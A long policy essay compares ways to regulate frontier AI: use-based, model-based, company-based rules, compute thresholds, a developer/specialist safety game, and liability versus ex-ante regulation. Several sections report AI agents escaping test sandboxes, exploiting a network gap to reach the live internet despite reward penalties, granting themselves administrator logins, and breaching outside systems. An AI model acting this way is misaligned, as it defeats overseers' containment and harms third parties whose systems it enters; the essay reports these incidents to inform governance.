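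Critics of Anthropic have focused on the fourth premise. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include Soares, Krueger and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day as the statement, 16 months after it published Anthropic's C+.

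The number of signatures is poor evidence, since people who disagree about nearly everything else may have signed for different reasons, and some have competing businesses. The specific charges are more useful. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's claims that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

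The last charge shows a weakness in the careful-builder argument. If it would be a disaster for a less careful rival to get ahead, then a promise to stop even if rivals don't looks like a mistake, and the careful developer has a principled reason to break it. The same reasoning could justify dropping any other precaution that slows the developer down. A company could give up the precautions that made it the most careful developer and still sincerely believe it was.

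None of this shows that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, and its critics' argument doesn't depend on that, because a company can be safer than every competitor and still be unsafe. Someone who believes Anthropic is safer than its rivals might reasonably prefer that it lead AI development and still want a law that slows all of them down.

### How much depends on intent

The evidence supports the modest reading of "depends", in which some risk exists without bad intent but bad intent increases it. Carelessness increases it too. A malicious user can get more help from a model with weak safeguards, and a malicious principal can get more from an obedient model. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because their forecast is about superintelligence, and nobody has been able to test how much a developer's care would matter with superintelligence.

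Leaving frontier development to trusted companies would make sense only if the differences between those companies were large compared with the risk they share. Grades between C+ and F don't show that, and neither do one developer's refusal rates. The leading developers also all say they want AI to be safe, so their stated intentions do little to help a lawmaker decide which of them to trust.

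## Regulating development, deployment, use or the company

Lawmakers who can't tell which developers to trust can still write rules for all of them, but they have to decide what the rules apply to. A law could apply to a model because of a property such as the amount of computing used to train it. It could apply to deployment, taking effect when someone makes a model available. It could apply to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or advising patients. Or it could apply to a company because of its size or spending, regardless of which models it is working on.

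What a law covers and what it requires are separate choices. A law might cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI and require those companies to test each model. Another might cover every model above a certain size and require the developers to vet their staff. People could describe either law as regulating models or companies, which is one reason the public debate is hard to follow.

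### The case for regulating use

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best argument for concentrating regulation on use. It argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. For example, phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, typically mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, but so do many honest emails. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no information about, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

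Narayanan and Kapoor think biology and disinformation present the same difficulty. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary laboratory science, so the only way to guarantee that a model won't help is to have it refuse all questions about bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

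They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. This is a better argument for regulating use than the complaint about burdens on small companies, because it would still apply if testing a model cost nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think developers should have some obligations. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They think tests before release should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and that outsiders should lead those tests. A developer has a reason not to look hard, because if it found a kind of misuse it couldn't prevent, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They also believe that developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since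 they profit from the good ones, but that the law has no way to make them.

Their examples, which date from early 2024, are mostly single steps in a longer crime. A model that writes one email has only that email to go on, but an agent that carries out a whole computer attack has access to the network, the stolen passwords and the files it is copying. The AI Security Institute's tests show that agents can now carry out such attacks on a simulated network. These agents have much of the context that the email-writing model lacks, so their developers can train them to recognise an attack and refuse.

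An agent can't always tell whether someone who asks it to attack a network has the owner's permission, since companies hire people to attack their networks and find the weaknesses. OpenAI responds by vetting people who want broader access to its models' hacking abilities. Vetting is a defence outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the developer does it. So even if they are right about where defences belong, a law might have to place duties on developers to get those defences built.

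Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He thinks it makes sense to put some safeguards in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. They had already allowed exceptions, such as training models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, so the disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are. The most important exception for catastrophic risk is harmful behaviour that nobody requested.

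### Behaviour that no user requested

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as "primarily about misuse" and say that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. They don't analyse these cases in detail, but the argument is weaker there because it depends on a user hiding something from the model. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal, it was doing harmless research for its own developer, and nobody had hidden anything from it. Knowing more about the person who wanted the research would not have given it a better reason to stay out.

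Defences at the point of use are also a clumsy way to deal with a model that generally tends to get around access controls, because every product that other companies build on the model can have the same fault. A hospital, a bank and a travel agency would each have to find and contain it, whereas the developer could try to correct it once. A legislature could not solve the problem by banning a use either, since the use in the Medicare case was research on medical spending.

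Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that the setting matters. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face breach showed that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can make a model much safer, so testing the model alone would give a misleading picture of the product. But OpenAI controlled the instructions and software as well as the model, so the result is a reason for regulators to look at a developer's whole system. It does not support regulating only the developer's customers.

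### Harm before anyone can buy the product

Rules about use normally start to apply once there is a product, and by then a model may have spent months acting inside the company. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test that day, another internal model found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login for itself.

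Other developers have had accidents in testing too. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. An outside partner had misconfigured the network isolation. The models reached real servers, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system, again after an outside testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

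Internal deployment creates a different kind of exposure, because the company deliberately gives the model access to important systems and information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages that need different safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model in their everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk.

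OpenAI also gives reasons why a model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. The model may not have finished its safety training. Researchers sometimes run it at a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. And during training a model takes far more actions than people can check one by one.

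Discouraging internal use altogether would be a mistake, because it is also how companies find problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It was much better for staff to discover those failures than for millions of customers to do so. A sensible rule would therefore govern what a model can access inside a company and who monitors it, rather than simply keeping it away from employees.

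Thieves can also take a model before its release, perhaps before it has had any safety training. Theft has much the same effect as publishing the weights, except that the developer didn't choose it and may not know it has happened. Since the danger comes from what the model can do, a duty to guard the weights has to begin when the model becomes capable, regardless of the planned release date.

Developers already accept the need for safeguards during development in their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires them for any model that reaches its highest risk category, "irrespective of deployment plans". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies commonly include conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, which can take place during training. A company may not follow its policy, but it would find it hard to argue that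 safeguards during development make no sense.

Someone who prefers to regulate use could reasonably reply that training an agent, or having it work on a company's own code, is also a use. Rules about those uses would still be rules about development.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A lot can happen without any customer involved. On 20 September 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent was working on a search task during a training run. OpenAI had meant it to use a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. The agent tried its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send a question to a public chatbot.

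OpenAI's monitoring system detected the model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. It took two and a half hours to stop the job. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument for why the work was safe enough, had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did catch the attempt in this instance.

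The September incident was minor, and OpenAI considered it less serious than earlier ones. Before the Hugging Face breach, training had accidentally reinforced cheating. In September, according to 北京商报, the reward system already penalised this kind of escape, but the agent escaped anyway. Correcting the reward evidently had not removed the behaviour, at least by that point in the training.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal work in which those models used tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards,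 and that it expected to have to pause again. ChatGPT and the API that other companies' software uses continued to operate normally throughout.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking the route in two independent layers of its network. Instead of restarting the affected run, it planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. Despite these improvements, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in late October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

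This was OpenAI's second interruption of the summer. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and a hold on the company's largest planned run. The company wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives some idea of how much a developer could save by not monitoring.

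The September pause is strong evidence that the development stage matters. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to locate the danger elsewhere, yet it stopped training and kept selling its products. A law limited to products and their users would not have covered that training.

It is much less clear whether a government would have handled it better. A regulator that inspected the company once a year would not have noticed the escape in 15 minutes. But OpenAI decided for itself what the pause would cover and when the new safeguards were good enough, and the pause did not bind its competitors. Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes a framework the company is writing for itself and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning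 run.

### Publishing the weights

OpenAI could abandon a training run in September and withdraw a model from its staff in July because it controlled every copy. A developer that has published its weights can do neither, so a regulator that misjudged the risk couldn't correct its mistake by ordering changes later. A law meant to influence the decision to publish has to apply before publication.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this than most people who write about catastrophic risk. They argue that if the important defences are outside the model, it may not matter much whether the weights are public. They want developers and governments to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other tools. In work with a larger group, they found that openly available models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial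 amount in the creation of intimate images without consent. They acknowledge that a company that keeps its weights private can review its users' activity and suspend their accounts.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but measurements of it go out of date. The finding about software flaws comes from 2024, long before any model broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network. A model weaker than those anyone can already download adds almost no risk when it is published, but publishing one as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would give that ability to anyone with suitable hardware, including people OpenAI's vetting would turn away.

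Because published weights can't be recalled, delaying publication is more valuable when the developer expects to learn something in the meantime. If six months of ordinary use would reveal whether a model has a dangerous ability, publishing immediately could deprive everyone of the chance to respond, while waiting would delay outside researchers' access by six months. This supports releasing in steps but not keeping weights private forever, and it no longer applies once an equally capable model is public.

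### SB 1047 and the compute threshold

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that would have regulated developers according to the models they trained. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A later amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for "critical harms" and reduce the risk of them. The bill defined these as certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to do so caused one.

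The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message he objected, among other things, that the bill did not consider whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They had also called the 10²⁶ figure rather arbitrary.

Most supporters defended the figure as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept that the law routinely uses rough substitutes, but think training compute is a bad one. OpenAI released o1 in the same month as the veto, having trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at writing code and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Such models also do better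 when they have more time to think, which takes computing power that a count of training operations leaves out.

Even the amount of computing used to train a model is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the work that a developer repeats after a training run crashes. A model that keeps learning after release might never stop adding to its total. If a model above the threshold helps to invent a more efficient training method, it is also unclear whether the law should cover a smaller model trained with that method. A legislature could answer these questions, but it would need to answer them precisely and revise the answers as the technology changed. Two states might answer them differently. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

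As computing gets cheaper and methods improve, a fixed threshold also starts to catch too many companies, including many that are far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would spread a regulator's few technical experts over too many models and hold back ordinary businesses.

These are serious problems, but a critic of compute thresholds needs to offer a better alternative. A law that applied directly to "dangerous models" would require someone to identify those models first, which is the main purpose of the testing. With a threshold, a developer at least knows, before it spends the money, whether the law will apply.

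### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose replacing the threshold for models with one for companies. A law might cover any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeded a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems, so regulators would have few to supervise. American law already regulates insurers and financial firms at the company level, partly because their products change too quickly for lawmakers to write rules for each one.

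Regulating the company also lets the law address risks that aren't properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention how a company protects its research secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. The incidents of 2026, which happened after they wrote, support their point. The Hugging Face breach involved cooperation between agents and gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and a regulator that examined each model separately could have missed both.

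They also apply the complaint about burdens to use-based regulation. It spares developers at first, but it can place duties on every hospital, bank and employer that wants to use AI, as they think the EU's AI Act and a 2025 Texas bill show. Some of those organisations will decide that AI isn't worth the paperwork, which hurts developers too. A law that covers ten rich companies might therefore cost the economy less than one that covers a hundred thousand users. This is a good reply to anyone who wants users to file assessments in advance, but it is weaker against Andreessen Horowitz, which mostly wants to punish people who use AI to break the law, because that places very little burden on honest users.

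The most serious objection to their proposal is that a small developer's model can also be dangerous, because danger depends on what a model can do. Suppose building a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion this year and the cost halves every year. After five years, it would cost about $31 million. A law that covered only companies spending more than $500 million a year would then miss most of the companies able to build such a model. Distillation could bring the cost down faster.

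Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that new kinds of danger are likely to appear first at the frontier, and that the main job of regulation for now is to discover them. If so, supervising the largest companies is a good way to do that. But once a society learns that an ability is dangerous, it will want to control it wherever it appears, and a compute threshold's tendency to cover more and more developers then seems like an advantage.

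Companies could evade a spending threshold too, by moving research to an affiliate or partner or by describing some of it as something else, and regulators would have to decide what counts as spending on AI. But governments have long experience with companies that rearrange their accounts, whereas nobody has much experience auditing training compute. A large company could also exceed the threshold by spending heavily on systems that pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that recommend films. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by covering only large companies with capable models, as California's later law, SB 53, does for some of its duties.

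Foreign developers make every approach harder, but they are less of a problem for rules about use. An American or European regulator may have little power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights on the internet, but it can regulate a local bank that installs the model. Someone who thinks it is usually best to regulate the AI company itself might still want rules for users as a backup.

### Dividing duties between developers and those who adapt their models

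A downstream developer that builds a medical assistant knows who its patients are and which records the system can open, which the original developer can't know. It makes sense for the downstream developer to test the system again after adapting it, limit what it can reach and report serious faults to the original developer. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in sharing the burden, but its suggestion could still be right.

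*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue against putting the whole burden downstream. The model is a game between a developer, who makes a general-purpose technology, and a specialist, who adapts it for some use. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer first brings the technology to a safety level, *d*, which the specialist can then raise to a final level, *s*, but cannot lower. The final product earns revenue in proportion to its safety, and the two share the money. If either walks away, both get nothing.

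Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, that they split it equally, and that the cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added. Then:

developer's payoff = 2*s* − *d*²

specialist's payoff = 2*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without any rule, each of them adds 1 unit of safety, because adding more would cost them more than it earns. The final safety level is 2, and each receives 4 − 1 = 3.

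Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring the product to a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the level of 2 it reached without regulation. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 1.6 whatever the developer does. If the developer does nothing, it receives 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is more than the 3 it had before. The specialist has to pay for all the safety, at a cost of 2.56, and is left with 0.64. That is still better than walking away, so the specialist goes ahead, and the regulation has reduced the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

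With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A lower floor has no effect, because the developer does better by investing as before. A higher floor makes the product safer, but the developer still leaves nearly all the work to the specialist.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
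|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 from the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.2 from the specialist | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 from the developer | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 from the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The last row is the most surprising, because regulating both the developer and the specialist makes the product safer and leaves both better off. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this. If the developer contributed 1.1 and trusted the specialist to do the same, the specialist would do slightly better by adding only 1, which would give it 3.2 instead of 3.19. The developer would then get 2.99, less than it gets with no agreement. It can foresee this, so it never contributes the extra 0.1. A rule that binds both prevents the specialist from contributing less, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may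 help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The figures in the table are an illustration with the shares fixed at one half. In the full model, the two sides bargain over the shares after the regulator has announced the rules, so a new rule could change the split. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple version, for any fixed split that gives both sides a share, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire. They also solved nearly 50,000 games in a version where the players invest in performance as well as safety, and found backfiring under each of the three kinds of bargaining they tried.

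The model is less informative about catastrophes than about ordinary product quality. It assumes that safer products earn more, which is plausible if safety means that a medical assistant gives fewer wrong answers. Customers will pay much less to prevent a disaster that would mostly kill other people. A developer that earned nothing from a kind of safety would probably invest nothing in it even without a rule, so a weak rule for specialists could not reduce its effort further. But the result in which both companies gain from regulation would also disappear, and they would probably lobby against regulation.

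The specialist in the game can also pay to make up for anything the developer leaves undone. In practice, a company that builds a medical assistant can filter its answers and restrict its access to records, but it may have no way to train the model not to break into websites. This strengthens the case for placing some duties on the original developer. Other simplifications make regulation look easier than it is. The game's regulator can measure safety exactly and detect every violation, and the specialist can never make the product less safe, although real adaptation sometimes does. The game also assumes that nothing can go wrong until the specialist has finished, so it leaves out accidents during training, which no duty on a specialist could prevent.

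## When to prevent harm and when to make its author pay

A law that places a duty on the right company can take effect before the harm or after it. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) note in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that since the 1990s, lawmakers dealing with digital technology have generally held providers liable only after somebody has broken the law. They have kept prior restrictions for exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

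Economists who compare the two approaches usually start from a case where making the company pay afterwards works perfectly. Suppose an accident would do $10 million of damage, and a $30,000 precaution would cut its chance from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $50,000 of damage on average, so it is worth buying. If the law makes the company pay for all the damage it causes, the company saves the same $50,000 on average and buys the precaution. No official has to know that the precaution exists. Liability goes wrong when the company's calculation differs from society's.

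### Four considerations

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator has to work out which precautions are worthwhile, whereas a court applying strict liability needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Regulators can get this badly wrong. The European Commission's draft AI Act, for example, required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues objected that these criteria are incompatible with basic statistical ideas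 in machine learning, and that demanding perfect data could deter companies from building AI systems at all.

But developers' advantage is smaller than in most industries. They understand the inner workings of their models poorly, and sometimes notice accidents only months later. Each developer also sees mainly its own accidents, so a regulator that heard about everyone's could notice a shared fault sooner.

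Ability to pay hardly matters when an agent spends someone's cryptocurrency, but it matters enormously in a catastrophe.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is a reason to favour regulation. AI companies are easy to find, but victims may not know that one was involved. Several organisations learned that AI agents had got into their systems only because the developer told them. If a developer expects victims to trace only one accident in five, it expects to pay only a fifth of the damage it causes. Courts could make up for this by multiplying the damages by five, provided the company could pay the larger sum. Heavy liability also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about accidents that nobody else has noticed.

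A regulator costs money every year, but a court does so only when somebody sues. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes for this reason that lawsuits deal better with very unlikely events, but it also favours regulation when the companies responsible are too poor to pay. An AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and far too expensive for anyone to pay for. Supervising frontier AI would be fairly cheap because so few companies develop it. A regulator that cost $500 million a year would justify its budget if it prevented a $1 trillion disaster once in 2,000 years.

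Shavell thinks that liability suits the typical private wrong, and that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. A customer who loses money because of a faulty AI accountant has an ordinary claim for damages. Andreessen Horowitz's preference for acting after harm is reasonable in that case, but much less so for an engineered pandemic.

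### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability. That person has no more to lose than if the liability were $30,000, and so has too little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

The same thing can happen to a very rich company if the harm is large enough. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. A precaution that would cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, so it would be worth $2 billion to society. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected payment only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would therefore decline to spend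 the $2 billion, even if nobody there wanted the harm or misjudged the risk.

Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A company that takes the care a court requires pays nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability it still pays whenever the precaution fails. If courts required the $2 billion precaution, buying it would save the company its whole expected payment of $1 billion. That still isn't enough to persuade this company, but it would persuade some richer ones:

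| Company's worth | Saving from the $2 billion precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence | When the company buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Never |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Under negligence only |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | Under either rule |

Some AI developers belong to companies worth far more than $500 billion, such as Google, so liability could persuade them to buy this precaution. They would still have too little incentive, though, to prevent harms that exceed their company's worth. If the possible harm were $10,000 billion, halving a 1% risk would be worth up to $50 billion to society, but under strict liability a company worth $2,000 billion would pay at most $10 billion to do it.

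Market value also overstates what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value comes from profits investors expect in the future, and these would probably disappear after a disaster. The prospect of that loss gives owners some reason to be careful, but they would face it even if nobody sued. Liability adds only the threat of losing whatever value was left.

A company's inability to pay for the harm it might cause affects whether it starts a risky project, as well as how much care it takes. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it could lose only those assets. Safety rules don't fully correct this. Suppose the law forced the AI company to buy the $2 billion precaution. The model would still have a 0.5% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, an expected loss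 of $5 billion, and the company would bear only $0.5 billion of it. If the company expected a profit of $3 billion after paying for the precaution, it would go ahead, although the total expected loss would exceed the profit by $2 billion. To prevent that, a regulator would have to decide whether the project should go ahead at all, and it might decide wrongly.

Shavell considers several other remedies and finds drawbacks in each. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the risk in advance, if an insurer would cover it. A minimum level of assets would keep out companies that could pay for the average loss but not the worst one, and a minimum of $1 trillion would keep out nearly every AI developer. Holding a parent company or shareholders liable helps if they have their own money and control what the company does. Criminal penalties can deter executives when the company has too little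 money at stake, but they are expensive to impose.

In the extreme case, no court survives to hear the claim, so the expected payment is zero whatever damages the statute sets. The people who run the company would presumably die too, which gives them a powerful reason to be careful even without any law. Liability adds nothing to that reason, so the law can help only by making the disaster less likely beforehand.

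### Using rules and liability together

Most economists long treated rules and liability as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell argues that using both is generally better. Regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about the risk, while companies take too little care under liability because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can guarantee some care from everyone, and liability can give a company a reason to do more when it knows its activity is unusually dangerous.

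Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine regulation with liability, which applies even if every company can pay and every victim sues. Under negligence law, a court decides after the accident how much care would have been enough, so the company has to guess when it chooses its precautions.

The 1987 version of the argument by Kolstad and colleagues describes the company's choice with four quantities. C(x) is the cost of taking care x, and A(x) is the expected harm that remains. R(x) is the chance that the court will demand more care than x, and q(x) is how quickly that chance falls as the company takes more care. The company keeps adding care until:

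marginal cost of care = R(x) × reduction in expected harm + q(x) × A(x)

The last term is the benefit of being less likely to lose in court. Suppose the ideal amount to spend on care is $10 million. At that point, an extra dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, and $4 million of expected harm remains. If the company thinks the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 million and $12 million, spending $10 million gives it an even chance of meeting that standard. An extra dollar of care then reduces the damages it expects to pay by 50 cents because it prevents harm, and by another dollar because it makes the company less likely to be found liable. The company therefore spends more than $10 million.

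If the standard could instead fall anywhere between $2 million and $18 million, an extra dollar of care barely improves the company's chances in court. The benefit from better chances falls to 25 cents, so each extra dollar is worth only 75 cents in total and the company spends less than $10 million. A legal minimum can help here. If the law requires at least $6 million of care, the company knows that no court will accept less, so the standard must lie between $6 million and $18 million. This raises the chance that $10 million will be too little from a half to two-thirds. An extra dollar is then worth exactly a dollar, and the company spends $10 million although the law requires only $6 million.

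With a minimum of $10 million, this company would spend too much, because it would still pay for extra protection against losing in court. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that a minimum used alongside liability should normally be lower than the ideal. They also find that a minimum makes matters worse if companies are already too careful. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later filled a gap in the argument in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*.

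Frontier AI resembles the example in which the legal standard of care is very uncertain. Kolstad and colleagues contrast car accidents, where companies and courts have long experience, with new technologies such as genetic engineering, where nobody knows what care a court will expect. AI developers have no settled practice for isolating a training run, and OpenAI changed its own several times in 2026. A modest legal minimum would probably make developers more careful, as long as courts could still demand more. If a statute protected developers who met the minimum from lawsuits, they would have no legal reason to exceed it.

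The case for a modest minimum doesn't extend to catastrophes. Kolstad and colleagues leave bankruptcy out of their model and recommend regulation alone when nobody could sue successfully. One of their examples is a harm so new that its consequences are unclear "but suspected of being catastrophic". Liability can't make up for a low standard in such cases, so the rule has to require the full amount of care. Network security that is a sensible minimum for preventing data theft, where liability encourages more, could be much too low for preventing a model's escape.

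### Harm that nobody can undo

Even a company with unlimited money cannot compensate the dead. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers dangers that victims can do something to avoid. It finds that relying on negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, and that the best policy may then combine regulation with liability. This finding applies better to a patient deciding whether to trust a medical chatbot than to a pandemic, which people can do much less to avoid.

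Some harms that kill nobody are also hard to reverse. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of election interference, since voters can't take back their votes. They add that a biased lending system does its damage over years, which gives people time to notice and correct it, whereas a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a fake video released days before an election may leave no time to respond.

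Regulators, like courts, can be too slow to stop harm. When OpenAI's agent reached the live internet in September, no official could have investigated and issued an order before the company stopped the job itself. Safeguards against harm that fast have to be running before it starts, so a law has to require them in advance.

The two approaches also divide the costs differently. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that when rules apply before harm occurs, developers pay at first and usually pass the cost on to customers. Under liability, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation, which may be slow, expensive and uncertain. People may never receive any if they can't afford a lawyer or if their individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, even when the total across all victims is large.

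Waiting does let society adjust policy in response to real harms, which Curl and Rozenshtein count as the main advantage of acting afterwards. The incidents of 2026, for example, led OpenAI to improve its grading and network isolation, and did fairly little harm to outsiders.

This works only if smaller accidents come first. Suppose one serious accident in 100 is catastrophic and the accidents are independent. The chance of getting through the first 20 without a catastrophe is about 82%, which leaves plenty of opportunity to learn. If one in five is catastrophic, the chance is about 1%. The proportion of accidents that are catastrophic could rise as models become more capable, since the same error would do more damage. A policy of waiting could therefore work well for several years and then fail badly.

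### The argument from disagreement

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, considers this a reason to rely on liability. Rules imposed before any harm occurs are expensive from the start, so legislators have to agree on roughly how large the risk is before they can agree on how much to spend. If they can't, the rules may be too weak or too strict. Liability avoids this problem because a company pays only if its system hurts someone. People who think AI is safe can support the same law as people who think it is dangerous, since the first group should expect developers to pay very little and the second should expect them to pay a lot.

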